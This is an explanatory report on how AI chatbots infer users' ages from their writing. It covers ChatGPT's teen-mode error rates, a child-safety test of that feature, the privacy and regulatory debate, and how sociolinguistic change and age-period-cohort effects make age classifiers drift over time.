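The classifier flags 133 people as minors, and 45 of them, about a third, are adults. It classifies 95% of adults correctly, but adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate places many adults under the rules for minors.

If a misrouted adult counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed minor as 9, the errors in the table total 45 + 108 = 153 units. Treating everyone as an adult would result in 900 units, as would treating everyone as a minor, so using the classifier reduces the harm by about five-sixths. On the service that closes accounts, where a misrouted adult counts as 6 units, the same errors total 378.

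Appeals can correct only some of these errors. If 30 of the 45 misrouted adults verify their age, 15 remain under the teen rules or without an account. The 12 missed minors have no reason to appeal, and most won't know the service made a mistake. A service that measured its classifier's errors by counting appeals would therefore count many of the misrouted adults but almost none of the missed minors.

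### What outsiders know about ChatGPT's errors

OpenAI had published neither of these error rates when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, as Robbie Torney of the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The main public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to Engadget's summary, OpenAI's system had "at one point" misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time, while around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm meets industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

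Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million missed minors a week, but this may be an overestimate. Some of the 100 million presumably gave their real age at sign-up, and ChatGPT puts them in the teen version whatever the classifier estimates. Neither Engadget nor The Decoder says whether the 12% included them, how OpenAI knew the true ages or what threshold it used. OpenAI may also have replaced the version of the classifier that made those errors.

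The two accounts also omit how many adults the system misrouted. Without that number, readers can't judge the classifier by the 12%, because OpenAI could miss fewer minors by lowering the threshold and flagging more adults. By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults, each additional percentage point of adults misrouted puts nine million more people under the wrong rules.

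The evidence about adults mistakenly given the rules for minors consists mostly of complaints like those in TechRadar's report. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often. Adults who run into a restriction are more likely to complain than those who rarely notice one, and minors mistaken for adults are unlikely to complain at all.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested for the opposite error. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission. Some also said they were 13. The institute found that none of this switched an account to the teen version or triggered an age check.

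ChatGPT used the stated age in its replies. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes one that began "At 13". Outdated slang can't explain this failure, because the chatbot had responded to a plain statement of age. Either the age never reached the system that sets the account's age category, or it carried too little weight to change the category within a week.

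The result is unlikely if recall is 88%, unless the test accounts were unusual. If each account had an independent 12% chance of being missed, the system would miss all three only about once in 580 attempts. But the accounts weren't independent, because they shared an adult stated age and the same test plan, and all were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI's system may weight the stated age heavily or need more than a week of activity before it moves an account. Adults posing as children may also use ChatGPT differently from real children in ways the system can detect.

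The test shows that a user with an adult date of birth can describe themselves as 13 for days and keep the adult version of ChatGPT. This is a serious gap, because age prediction is needed to find minors who lie about their age at sign-up. The test can't provide a recall figure for ChatGPT, and it didn't measure how many real adults the system misroutes.

Fowler, who writes about the test as a member of the institute, argues that seven days is too long. Recall doesn't measure this delay if it counts only whether a classifier eventually flags each minor. A system could reach 88% recall and still leave every new teenage user on the adult rules for a month. The institute wants OpenAI to disclose how quickly the teen protections should start. It also recommends treating every user as a minor until they verify they are an adult.

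### The privacy dispute

The institute's proposal would make age inference largely unnecessary, but many more people would need to verify their age. In the example with 1,000 users, all 900 adults would have to show a document or their face to get the adult version, compared with at most 45 under the classifier. The strongest privacy argument for inference is that most adults never have to do this.

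Inference also reduces users' privacy, because the service has to examine the behaviour of everyone whose age it estimates. Most people who discuss their health, families and work with chatbots don't intend to provide evidence of their age. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's system uses general topics and, occasionally, language analysis. Constantin objects that ChatGPT for Teens could normalise both age prediction and verification, so that people of any age have to give up more information to use a language model. The objection may still be valid even though Constantin was writing for Proton, which has a commercial interest in it because it sells a rival assistant that doesn't estimate users' ages.

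Verification ends age prediction on a ChatGPT account, so users who dislike having their behaviour analysed can give Persona a selfie or a document instead, if their account offers the option. They can also email OpenAI to object. Others object more to verification itself. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Such people never verify, so those who do are not a representative sample of users.

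The two companies receive different information from these checks:

- **OpenAI:** Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI doesn't receive either, but it does receive a date of birth or an age prediction, and it stores this information.
- **Anthropic:** Yoti deletes the images and personal data as soon as it has checked the user's age. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail.

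A pass or fail result is enough to decide whether an adult can have full access. A date of birth reveals more, but it also lets OpenAI move a verified 17-year-old to the adult version when they turn 18. In either case, users have to trust an outside company to delete their data and can't easily check that it has.

### What the law asks for

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, some services must check ages with methods that are "highly effective" at telling children from adults. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, set out four criteria in guidance published in January 2025. A method should be technically accurate, meaning that it gets ages right under test conditions. It should be robust enough to work in real conditions, including when children try to get round it. It should be reliable, with reproducible results based on trustworthy evidence. It should also be fair, so that it doesn't work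 much worse for some groups than for others.

Ofcom chose not to set a maximum error rate for any of these criteria. It expects providers to test methods that rely on statistical models or AI and to monitor them in use, but it doesn't set a deadline for retesting classifiers. Its examples of methods that could be highly effective include matching a face to an identity document and estimating age from a face or an email address. Inferring age from a person's writing isn't among them, though the list isn't exhaustive.

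These criteria don't apply to every chatbot. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers generative AI services if, for example, they let users share what they generate with one another or can produce pornography. The distinction between accuracy and robustness is still useful for chatbots outside the Act, because a frozen classifier tested only on old messages could look accurate without being robust in use.

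The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors online ask platforms to consider whether an age check is accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory, and they don't set a numerical error rate either.

In September 2025, New York's attorney general proposed rules for social media feeds that would limit how often an age check could mistake minors for adults, with stricter limits for younger children. The proposal was not written for chatbots, but separate limits by age would address a weakness in using a single recall figure, the share of all minors a classifier correctly identifies. For example, if a test includes equal numbers of 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, a classifier that catches 98% of the 13-year-olds and 78% of the 17-year-olds has an overall recall of 88%. A classifier with those rates reversed has the same overall recall, but it would leave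 22% of the 13-year-olds on the adult rules instead of 2%.

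## Telling age-grading from generational change

A classifier's error rates will stay the same from year to year only if 16-year-olds and 26-year-olds keep differing in the same ways. That depends on whether people keep their teenage language habits as they grow up. A habit that people drop at about 20, and that the next teenagers take up, can remain a sign of youth for decades. But if people keep the habit, it will soon be just as common among those in their twenties.

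Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between groups of people, worked on this problem long before age classifiers existed. Most of their evidence comes from speech. They usually distinguish four patterns, based on whether individuals change as they age and whether the community changes over the decades.

| Pattern | One person over a lifetime | The community over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Keeps the same usage | Stays the same |
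| Age-grading | Changes with age | Stays the same, because each generation repeats the change |
| Generational change | Keeps the usage of their youth | Changes as new cohorts replace old ones |
| Communal change | Changes along with everyone else | Changes at all ages together |

Stable features can't help a classifier infer age, because people of every age share them. For example, Torontonians raise the vowel in words like "trap" in some contexts, and */u/-fronting and /æ/-raising in Toronto families* (2020) treats this as a stable feature of the local accent.

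A well-known case of age-grading also comes from Ontario. Many children there call the last letter of the alphabet "zee", as Americans do, and switch to the Canadian "zed" as they grow up. The linguist J. K. Chambers documented the switch in successive generations. Because new children kept picking up "zee" and later growing out of it, it remained a sign of youth.

Generational change is easiest to see in "be like", used to introduce a quotation ("She was like, no way"). William Labov (2016) traced it through recordings of 150 Philadelphians made between 1973 and 2012. It first appeared in 1979. In the 1980s it spread among people in their twenties and thirties who had been adolescents when it arose. Wagner and Tagliamonte (2016) likewise concluded that the generation they studied had acquired "be like" in childhood, used it more in adolescence and kept it as adults. Someone who picked it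 up at 16 in 1979 is 63 in 2026 and may well still say it.

In communal change, adults of all ages take up a new usage, so it can spread without younger speakers replacing older ones. Members of the US Congress once used "articles" largely for physical goods but later used it mainly for pieces of writing. In *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that older members made this switch only slightly later than younger ones.

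Real communities don't always fit the table. Some adults partly adopt a change that younger people are leading, while their friends don't. Sociolinguists call this lifespan change. French speakers in Montreal, for example, were switching from an "r" made with the tip of the tongue to one made further back. Gillian Sankoff and Hélène Blondeau (2007) found that some adults adopted the new "r", although most kept the one they had grown up with.

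### What a snapshot leaves open

Suppose a company finds in 2026 that 40% of its 16-year-old users, 20% of its 26-year-olds and 10% of its 36-year-olds use a certain informal spelling. These figures fit both age-grading and generational change, but the two patterns would produce different results in 2036.

| Age | 2026 | 2036 under age-grading | 2036 under generational change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40% | 40% | Depends on the new cohort |
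| 26 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 36 | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Under age-grading, a classifier could keep using the spelling as evidence of age. Under generational change, the spelling would be as common among 26-year-olds in 2036 as it was among 16-year-olds in 2026. Collecting ten times as many messages in 2026 would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which column is right, because everyone aged 26 that year was also born at about the same time. The company can't separate the effect of being 26 from the effect of when they grew up.

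Sociolinguists often have data from only one point in time, and many of them interpret the differences between age groups as generational change. They treat a 60-year-old's speech as a record of how people spoke when the 60-year-old was young, an approach called apparent time. This has worked fairly well for pronunciation, because most adults change their accents little, but it fails when adults do change how they speak.

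Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015) warned in *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a survey of computer-based research on language and society, that the datasets used for age prediction usually come from one date, so several explanations fit the age differences in them. A classifier can be accurate on such a dataset whichever explanation is true, so its developers have no reason to notice the ambiguity until the data are old.

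### Going back to the same places

A trend study samples the same age groups at a later date, using different people. The best-known series began in the autumn of 1962, when Labov went into three Manhattan department stores and asked employees where to find something he knew was on the fourth floor. "Fourth floor" contains two r's that a New Yorker might or might not pronounce. He then got them to repeat the answer, which usually gave him two more examples.

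People monitor their speech in a recorded interview, so the interview itself interferes with the data, as Labov's *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores* explains. His method was meant to avoid this, since store employees giving directions didn't know that anyone was studying them. The survey was also easy to copy. Joy Fowler repeated it in 1986 and Patrick-André Mather in 2009. Becker and Aston's *(R) we there yet* (2012) gives the share of employees in each survey who pronounced every "r".

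| Store | 1962 | 1986 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saks (expensive) | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Macy's (mid-priced) | 20% | 24% | 43% |
| S. Klein (cheap) or a substitute | 4% | 7% | 5% |

Gregory Guy later observed 160 people at each of the two surviving stores, extending the series to 54 years. In *Saks vs. Macys*, Guy reports that the share pronouncing every "r" had risen to 2.8 times Labov's figure at both stores. Age-grading alone cannot explain this rise, since it would have left the figures level.

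They also show that a single survey can be badly misleading. At Saks in 1962, younger employees pronounced "r" more often than older ones, as one would expect if its use was rising, but at Macy's older employees pronounced it more often. Use of "r" at Macy's more than doubled by 2009, though anyone who assumed that adults' speech doesn't change would have predicted that it was dying out. Guy suggests that the change began among higher-status speakers and that people of lower status picked it up as adults. In the latest survey, younger employees at Macy's pronounced "r" more often than older ones, as expected.

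A 2008 survey of the stores by Guy and his students gives further evidence that adults changed their pronunciation. More than half of the Macy's employees over 50 pronounced every "r". When they were young, in 1962, Labov had found that only 20% of Macy's employees did so. Guy (2016), in *English in New York, 50 Years After*, infers that many of the older employees had probably changed during adulthood, which would mean that the 2008 age differences understated the speed of the change. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the students judged ages by eye, and someone aged 10 in 1962 could have come to pronounce "r" more often than the adults of that time while still at school.

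Another weakness of trend studies is that the two samples may differ in more than their date. S. Klein closed in 1976, so Mather had to use two other stores, Filene's Basement and Loehmann's. Linguistics Research Digest (2013) reports that most of the sales assistants were white in 1962, whereas by 2009 most of those at Macy's and the two cheaper stores were African American or Hispanic. Mather answered that they still represented the English of the city, which is reasonable if the question is how New Yorkers speak. It is less helpful for working out how any one group changed, because African American speakers had lower rates of "r" than white speakers in all the earlier surveys that Becker and Aston reviewed. The change in workforce may therefore have hidden part of the increase in "r".

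A chatbot company comparing its teenage users of 2023 with those of 2026 would face the same difficulty. If the early users were mostly keen programmers and the later ones include nearly everyone at school, the two groups' writing would differ even if no teenager had changed how they write.

### Going back to the same people

A panel study avoids this problem by recording the same people again. The researchers have to wait for their subjects to age and then find them, and the people they find may differ from those they have lost.

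The Montreal interviews of 1971 and 1984 show why the effort is worthwhile. French has two common ways to talk about the future. "Je partirai" (I will leave) marks the future with the verb's ending, while "je vais partir" (I'm going to leave) uses a separate verb. The form with the separate verb has been becoming more common in Quebec for at least 150 years, and younger speakers used it more. Both patterns suggested generational change, so Wagner and Sankoff (2011), in *Age grading in the Montréal French inflected future*, expected individual speakers to be stable. But when they followed 60 people over the 13 years, two-thirds of them shifted towards the older form.

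So the community was slowly giving up "je partirai" while many of its members used it more as they got older, which means that age-grading and long-term change were working in opposite directions. The snapshot correctly showed where the language was going, but it would have given the wrong forecast for most individuals. For someone building an age classifier, the forecast for individuals matters at least as much, because the users in the training data will be older when the classifier is in use.

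A panel study isn't enough on its own either. If the same people write a new word twice as often at 26 as they did at 16, they may be doing what people always do at that age, or everyone may have taken up the word. A trend study would distinguish the two, because communal change would also raise use among the new 16-year-olds. If a trend study finds that 26-year-olds use the word more than 26-year-olds did a decade ago, a panel can show whether they already used it in their teens or learned it since.

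Some studies have both re-recorded the same speakers and sampled a new generation. Nahkola and Saanilahti (2004) studied 14 changes in a rural Finnish town, using recordings from 1986 and 1996. In ten of them, the speakers recorded twice had moved in the direction of the change, but the next generation had moved further. Sankoff and Blondeau's work on the Montreal "r" also combined the two methods. Both results suggest that developers of age classifiers should expect individuals to change as well as generations. A new form can spread mainly through young people while older people adopt it more slowly, so that it becomes a weaker sign of youth each year but still has some value.

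Whichever method researchers choose, they have to compare language from similar situations. New Yorkers of every class, for example, pronounced more "r"s when they were speaking carefully. If someone's teenage data came from chats with friends and their adult data from conversations with a chatbot, the difference between the two might have nothing to do with age.

### Why new forms peak around 17

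In many snapshots of a language at one point in time, speakers in their late teens use a new form most. Children use it less, and among adults its use declines with age.

In Labov's model, small children learn to talk from their caregivers, so they begin with an adult's level of the new form. From about the age of four, they start to follow other children and move further along with the change each year, until their usage settles sometime in their late teens. A 17-year-old has had twelve of these yearly steps, a 13-year-old eight and a 9-year-old four. A 30-year-old also had twelve, but began when the change was less advanced. The 17-year-old is therefore the furthest along, but the 13-year-old will overtake today's 17-year-old in four years.

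Labov chose 17 for convenience and didn't claim that language settles at exactly that age. Of nine Philadelphia sound changes led by women, eight peaked among female speakers aged 13 to 16 and one among those aged 17 to 29.

In *To peak or not to peak*, Sali Tagliamonte and Alexandra D'Arcy tested whether grammar and conversational habits have the same peak. Their Toronto recordings covered 152 people aged 9 to 92 and nearly 21,000 places where a speaker could have chosen a new form. They looked at six changes, including "be like", "like" at the start of a sentence, and "so" in phrases such as "so weird". They found the expected peak in both men and women, and it was clearest in new and fast-moving changes. That fits the model, because a nearly complete change advances too little each year to produce much of a peak.

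Among Canadians in their twenties, "be like" rose from 13% of the verbs introducing quotations in 1995 to 58% in 2002.

In data from a single date, the fall after age 17 looks just like age-grading, as if young adults were dropping the new form when they started work. Researchers ruled this out for "be like" using later recordings of Toronto teenagers and young adults, made at more than one date. The adults had lower rates because their usage had settled earlier in the change.

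Because use of new forms peaks around age 18, a high rate suggests that someone is about that age but doesn't show whether they are above or below a service's age limit of 18. The age groups in these studies don't separate minors from adults either, because one group combines 17-year-olds with adults aged 18 to 29.

Younger children pose a different problem, because use of a new form can peak in the late teens. Suppose 17-year-olds use a form 60% of the time, and 11-year-olds and 30-year-olds both use it 35% of the time. A logistic regression that gives the form a single weight will treat the 11-year-old and the 30-year-old alike. If the model has learned to associate the form with younger writers, it will rate the 11-year-old as less likely to be a minor than the 17-year-old. Other cues, such as talk about primary school, may correct the mistake, and a more flexible model could learn the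 peak. But a developer who tested only on older teenagers wouldn't discover that the model was missing the youngest minors.

Holmes-Elliott notes that researchers have found the peak across a range of dialects and types of feature. It isn't universal, though. */u/-fronting and /æ/-raising in Toronto families* reports that in 19 families with children aged 4 to 12, the youngest children were the most advanced in a vowel change, whereas the model predicts that the older ones should lead. Typed text wouldn't show how the vowel is pronounced, but the result is a reason not to assume that the steps always add up in the same way.

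### When older adults keep up

Most evidence for generational change comes from accents and grammar, but age classifiers depend heavily on words, and adults keep learning words all their lives. Kamath and colleagues ran the largest test of whether adults also take up new meanings, using 7.9 million speeches given in the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. The date of each speech and the age of each speaker are on record, which is rare for a collection this large.

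They began with about 100 words that were likely to have changed in meaning. To sort the uses of a word into senses, they hid the word and had a language model predict what could replace it. If the likely replacements for "articles" were "items" and "goods", the speaker meant objects, while "papers" and "stories" pointed to journalism. They kept the 163 senses, from 81 words, whose frequency had clearly changed.

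For each sense, they then estimated a number, α, that measures how far age holds a speaker back. In their model, a person of a given age speaking in a given year uses the word as though the year were

year − α × age,

apart from individual variation. If α is 0, age makes no difference and the change is communal, or a "zeitgeist" change in the researchers' term. If α is 1, a 60-year-old speaks like a 40-year-old of 20 years before, which is what generational change would produce.

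The average α was 0.13, much closer to communal change. For two speakers 20 years apart, that means a lag of 0.13 × 20, or about two and a half years. α varied by word, and 90% of the statistically clear results lay between −0.09 and 0.39, so the older speaker could be anywhere from about two years ahead to eight years behind. Older members were ahead in calling countries "satellites", for instance. The few individuals with enough speeches to follow over time had also changed. Most of the heaviest users of "outstanding" used it less and less to mean "still remaining", broadly in step with everyone else.

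If teenage slang behaved like this, a new word would stop distinguishing teenagers from their parents within a few years of catching on. There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Nobody in the data was under 25, so the study misses the ages when people usually start such changes. Members of Congress are also an unusual group, and their speeches are fairly formal. Staff draft many of these speeches, so some of a 70-year-old member's up-to-date vocabulary may come from a 30-year-old aide.

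Events can also change which sense of a word people need. During the Cold War, politicians of all ages had reason to talk about Soviet satellites, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that some of the words they studied may have changed in use because the world changed. A teenager's new word for "charming" meets no such need, so a 50-year-old can ignore it.

Kamath told Dolan (2025), in *Researchers fed 7.9 million speeches into AI*, that the results are evidence that parents and grandparents can use "sick" to mean "cool". That claim goes some way beyond what the speeches show. Morgan Sonderegger, another researcher on the study, was more careful, saying in a McGill University statement that further study was needed to find out whether their methods could predict the uptake of teenage slang.

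Psychological research offers some evidence that adults keep learning word meanings. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* concludes that people adjust their understanding of words throughout life as usage shifts. The adjustment may slow them down. In *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use*, people aged 45 to 55 took longer to process words whose meanings had changed between 1970 and 2000, while people under 25 had no such delay. But people can understand a new usage without writing it themselves, as many parents do with "rizz".

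### Slang, spelling, punctuation and emoji

Two possible explanations for why new word meanings spread quickly among adults lead to opposite predictions about slang. The first is that single words may be easier for adults to learn than a new vowel, which has to fit into a whole system of sounds. If so, adults should pick up slang quickly too. The second is that people may judge one another's accents more than their choice of word senses. A senator who uses "package" to mean a set of bills, for example, isn't mocked for it. But people do judge slang, and an adult who uses teenagers' slang may look ridiculous, so many adults would avoid it even though it is easy to learn.

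It also matters whether a classifier uses the amount of slang or the particular words. Truman State University's *Teenagers and Young Adults*, a teaching page, says that every generation develops its own slang and that slang use peaks in late adolescence and early adulthood. If so, the amount is age-graded and the words change from one generation to the next. A measure of how much current slang someone writes could then stay useful for decades if somebody kept the list of slang up to date. A fixed list would keep identifying the same generation as its members grew older. The page gives no data for either claim, though, and a peak that runs into early adulthood would again fall on both sides of 18.

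"Be like" is the closest to slang of the expressions with a long record, and most of the evidence indicates that people keep using it as they age. It may be a poor guide to words such as "rizz", because people quote one another constantly and have little reason to stop using "be like" once it has become the ordinary way to do so. A fashionable adjective has many alternatives and is easier to drop.

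The evidence on the abbreviation "lol" from the first section fits more than one pattern. The Toronto teenagers who were giving it up look like an example of age-grading, but the older Facebook users who still wrote it could be an earlier cohort that kept the habit, which would fit generational change.

Other informal spellings may well be age-graded, because schools teach standard spelling and many employers expect it. But automatic correction on phones can remove a misspelling from everyone's messages at once, which would look like communal change even though nobody had learned the correct spelling.

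There is even less evidence on punctuation and emoji. No published panel study appears to follow people's use of either from their teens into adulthood. New emoji reach users of all ages in the same software updates, so all ages could start using them together, as in communal change, though the meanings people give them might still differ by cohort. Someone who leaves out full stops with friends may also use them with a chatbot.

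Social media and messaging companies probably have the data to settle some of this, since many people who joined as teenagers are now adults. Chatbot records cover a much shorter period. Someone who began using ChatGPT at 15, in the month it launched, is now 19.

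## How language change alters a classifier's errors

A company can find out that its age classifier is going out of date by checking whether people of each age still write as people of that age did when it collected the training data. It doesn't need to know whether age-grading, generational change or communal change is responsible. A simple model illustrates why, using invented numbers rather than measurements of any real word.

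### Why the three effects can't be separated

Take a marker, meaning any feature of writing that a classifier might use, such as a slang word or a spelling. Suppose the chance that someone uses it depends on their age (a), their birth year (b) and the date (t). The model works with log-odds, the same scale that logistic regression uses. If the probability of using the marker is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 60% chance has log-odds of about 0.4, and a 10% chance about −2.2. The simplest version adds three straight-line effects to a constant, k:

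log-odds = k + αa + βb + γt

Here α is the effect of being a year older (age-grading), β is the effect of being born a year later (generational change), and γ is the effect of a calendar year passing for everyone (communal change).

These effects are tangled together because t = a + b. Someone born in 2010 is 16 in 2026, ignoring birthdays. Now add any number c to both α and β, and subtract it from γ. The log-odds change by

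ca + cb − ct = c(a + b − t) = 0.

The new values predict exactly the same usage at every age in every year, so no set of messages could reveal which values are correct. For example, α = −0.2 with no other effects means that people use the marker less as they get older. The same usage would result from β = 0.2, γ = −0.2 and no age effect, which means that each cohort uses the marker more than the last while everyone uses it less each year.

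Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort identification problem, where "period" means the date. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, describe the same shift by an arbitrary constant, and report that hundreds of articles have produced little agreement on how to analyse such data. Bell (2020), in *Age period cohort analysis*, gives an example in which all three effects equal 1. The data would be identical if the date effect were 2 and the others were zero, or if the age and birth-year effects were both 2 and the date effect were zero. Julia Rohrer, writing in the LIFE Newsletter (2025), points out that the problem would remain even if researchers observed everyone in a population for their whole lives.

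Some apparent solutions rely on hidden assumptions. Merging 18- and 19-year-olds into one age group breaks the exact relation between age, birth year and date, which lets the software produce an estimate. But Bell warns that merging a different pair of groups can change the estimate greatly, even though both versions fit the data equally well. Another popular method, the hierarchical age-period-cohort model, usually puts the straight-line effect of birth year close to zero. A company that applied it to slang would be assuming away steady generational change, one of the main things it needs to detect.

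Knowledge of the subject can make some explanations more believable than others. Gelman (2008), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, imagines that Americans of all ages become 1% more Democratic each year, that individuals become 1% more Republican with each year of age, and that each cohort is 1% more Republican than the one before. The three trends cancel out, so none of them would show in the data, but Gelman doubts that this combination makes much political sense. Likewise, if a marker's use at each age never changes, age-grading is a more natural explanation than a rise between cohorts that a communal decline happens to cancel exactly. Choosing between them is still a judgement, since the data fit both.

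### What each kind of study measures

Although the separate effects are out of reach, some combinations of them can be measured, because c cancels out.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Trend study | Same age, one year later | β + γ |
| Panel study | Same people, one year later | α + γ |
| Snapshot | Same date, people one year older | α − β |

In a snapshot, people who are a year older were also born a year earlier, so β has a minus sign. The snapshot result always equals the panel result minus the trend result.

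Rohrer's newsletter article shows how far these results can be from the effect of age itself. In its simulated data, an outcome rises by 0.4 for each year of age, falls by 0.3 for each calendar year and rises by 0.5 for each later birth year. Instead of the 0.4 rise due to age, a panel study would show a rise of 0.1 a year, and a snapshot would show people a year older scoring 0.1 lower.

An age classifier depends on the trend result. Replacing b with t − a in the model gives

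log-odds = k + (α − β)a + (β + γ)t.

A classifier trained at one date learns how usage differs between ages at that date. In later years, the difference in log-odds between one age and the next is still α − β, but usage at every age shifts by β + γ per year. If β + γ is zero, people of any given age use the marker as often in 2030 as people of that age did in 2026, so the classifier stays valid for this marker. If β + γ isn't zero, the classifier drifts, and a trend study can detect the drift without determining how much of it is generational and how much is communal.

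A panel study can mislead here because it would find large changes in people under pure age-grading, when the classifier still works, and none under pure generational change, when the classifier steadily goes out of date. *Generations, lifespans, and the zeitgeist* (Fruehwald, 2017) describes a real example of generational change, using interviews recorded in Philadelphia between 1973 and 2012. Speakers were replacing "uh" with "um", and those born later used "um" more. But people with the same birth year used it at about the same rate whatever year they were interviewed. The study compared different people from each cohort instead of re-recording the same ones. This method also measures α + γ if the samples are comparable.

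As Fosse and Winship note, the division between causes also makes no difference to a forecast that simply extends the straight lines. But it matters when a company has to judge whether those lines will continue. A phone update that corrects everyone's spelling may change usage only once, whereas a new cohort turns 13 every year.

A company can learn more about the cause by adding assumptions and calculating the range of answers they allow. For example, *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) reported the measurable sums first, then the largest and smallest effects consistent with its assumptions. Suppose a trend study of some slang finds β + γ = 0.2 and a panel study finds α + γ = 0.05. If ageing by itself never makes people use more slang, α can't be above zero, so γ must be at least 0.05. If being born later never makes people use less of it, β can't be below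 zero, so γ can be at most 0.2. Under these assumptions, at least part of the increase is communal.

Even when β + γ is zero, the probability that someone who uses the marker is a minor can change if the service's mix of ages changes. Suppose 60% of minors and 10% of adults use the marker. On a service where 20% of users are minors, 60% of the people who use the marker are minors. If minors fall to 10% of users and nobody changes how they write, that figure drops to 40%.

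### What the straight lines leave out

Language habits rarely change by the same amount with every year of age. A straight line can't represent the peak in new forms around age 17, or speakers whose language changes through adolescence and then largely stabilizes, as *Modeling language change across the lifespan* describes.

Sudden or uneven changes are easier to attribute to age, date or birth year than steady trends are. If usage at all ages jumps in one year and falls back the next, the date must be responsible, because an age effect would appear at the same age in every cohort. Rohrer cautions that this works only if the three effects don't interact. When age groups are wider than the interval between surveys, some repeating patterns could belong to either the date or the birth year, according to *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026). A company that collected data every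 year but sorted users into five-year age groups would have this problem with five-year cycles.

Interactions are probably common in language. The model assumes that a calendar year affects people of all ages equally, but Fruehwald found an exception in a Philadelphia vowel. In the 1980s, middle-aged and older men there moved away from the newer pronunciation, while men of about 25 hardly changed. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that treating the three effects as independent and additive is a conceptual error. On this view, a cohort effect is an interaction between age and date. That describes slang well, since a new word may arrive when 14-year-olds are ready to adopt it and 50-year-olds are not.

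For age classifiers, the model's most important limitation is that it shifts a word's usage in the same direction at every age. It therefore can't describe slang that each generation replaces, because use of those words falls among minors while rising among young adults.

### Slang that is replaced

Suppose 60% of people born from 2009 to 2013 use a certain slang word and keep using it as they grow up. Only 10% of everyone else uses it, including children born later, who have their own slang. In 2026, a company trains a classifier that flags anyone who uses the word. Age is the current year minus the birth year, and the company has the same number of users from each birth year.

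| Year | Born, ages 13–17 | Flagged, ages 13–17 | Born, ages 18–22 | Flagged, ages 18–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2009–2013 | 60% | 2004–2008 | 10% |
| 2028 | 2011–2015 | 40% | 2006–2010 | 30% |
| 2030 | 2013–2017 | 20% | 2008–2012 | 50% |
| 2031 | 2014–2018 | 10% | 2009–2013 | 60% |

In 2030, of the birth years that use the word heavily, only 2013 is still under 18, so the rate for ages 13 to 17 is one-fifth of 60% plus four-fifths of 10%, or 20%. Four of the five birth years aged 18 to 22 use the word heavily, which gives 50%. In four years, recall has fallen from 60% to 20%, and the share of young adults whom the classifier misroutes has risen from 10% to 50%. By 2029 the classifier flags a higher proportion of young adults than of minors, and by 2031 the original rates are reversed, at 10% for minors and 60% for young adults.

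The company could recognise this pattern by comparing the ages of the group with heavy use at the two dates, which are 13 to 17 in 2026 and 17 to 21 in 2030. Gelman proposed the same comparison for American voters, asking whether the party loyalties of 40-year-olds in 2006 matched those of 36-year-olds in 2002. A pattern that consistently moves up four years of age in four calendar years suggests a cohort effect, and one that stays at the same ages suggests an age effect.

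Checking each age group separately is also important. Among everyone aged 13 to 22, 35% use the word in both 2026 and 2030, so a trend study that combined the age groups would find no change.

### Which users the errors affect

The consequences would differ if use of the word had followed another pattern after 2026. In each row below, the classifier starts by flagging 60% of minors and 10% of adults.

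| What happens after 2026 | Ages 13–17 flagged in 2030 | Ages 18–22 flagged in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| People drop the word at 18, and new teenagers take it up | 60% | 10% |
| People keep the word, and new teenagers don't take it up | 20% | 50% |
| People keep the word, and new teenagers also take it up | 60% | 50% |
| Adults of all ages take it up | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone stops using it | 0% | 0% |

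With pure age-grading, in the top row, nothing breaks.

When people keep using a word as they age and new teenagers also adopt it, the extra errors fall on young adults. Sometimes each new cohort uses the word more than the last. Suppose people born in 2008 use it in 20% of their messages, with two percentage points more for each later birth year and two fewer for each earlier one, down to zero. In 2026, 17-year-olds use it in 22% of messages and 18-year-olds in 20%, so a classifier that flags anyone above 21% would separate minors from adults perfectly. In 2030, the people born in 2009 are 21 and still use it in 22% of messages. The classifier still flags every minor, but it also wrongly flags everyone aged 18 to 21.

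In the straight-line model, the boundary moves by −(β + γ)/(α − β) years of age per calendar year, because this keeps the log-odds at the boundary constant. With generational change alone, the boundary moves by exactly one year of age per calendar year, whether each cohort uses the marker more than the one before, as with "um", or less, as with "uh".

Communal change can move the boundary much faster. In the congressional speeches that Kamath and colleagues studied, speakers lagged by an average of only 0.13 years for each extra year of age. If a teenage word spread at that rate, people of nearly 26 would use it as much as 18-year-olds had a year earlier (1/0.13 is about 7.7). Slang may well spread more slowly, but once adults have fully caught up, a classifier that relies on the word will misroute adults of every age.

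If people of all ages come to use a youthful marker less, the classifier misses more minors. Suppose an informal spelling is age-graded, with α = −0.2, and autocorrect reduces everyone's use of it, with γ = −0.1. The classifier's age boundary then falls by half a year each year. After four years it has dropped from 18 to 16, so the classifier labels 16- and 17-year-olds as adults.

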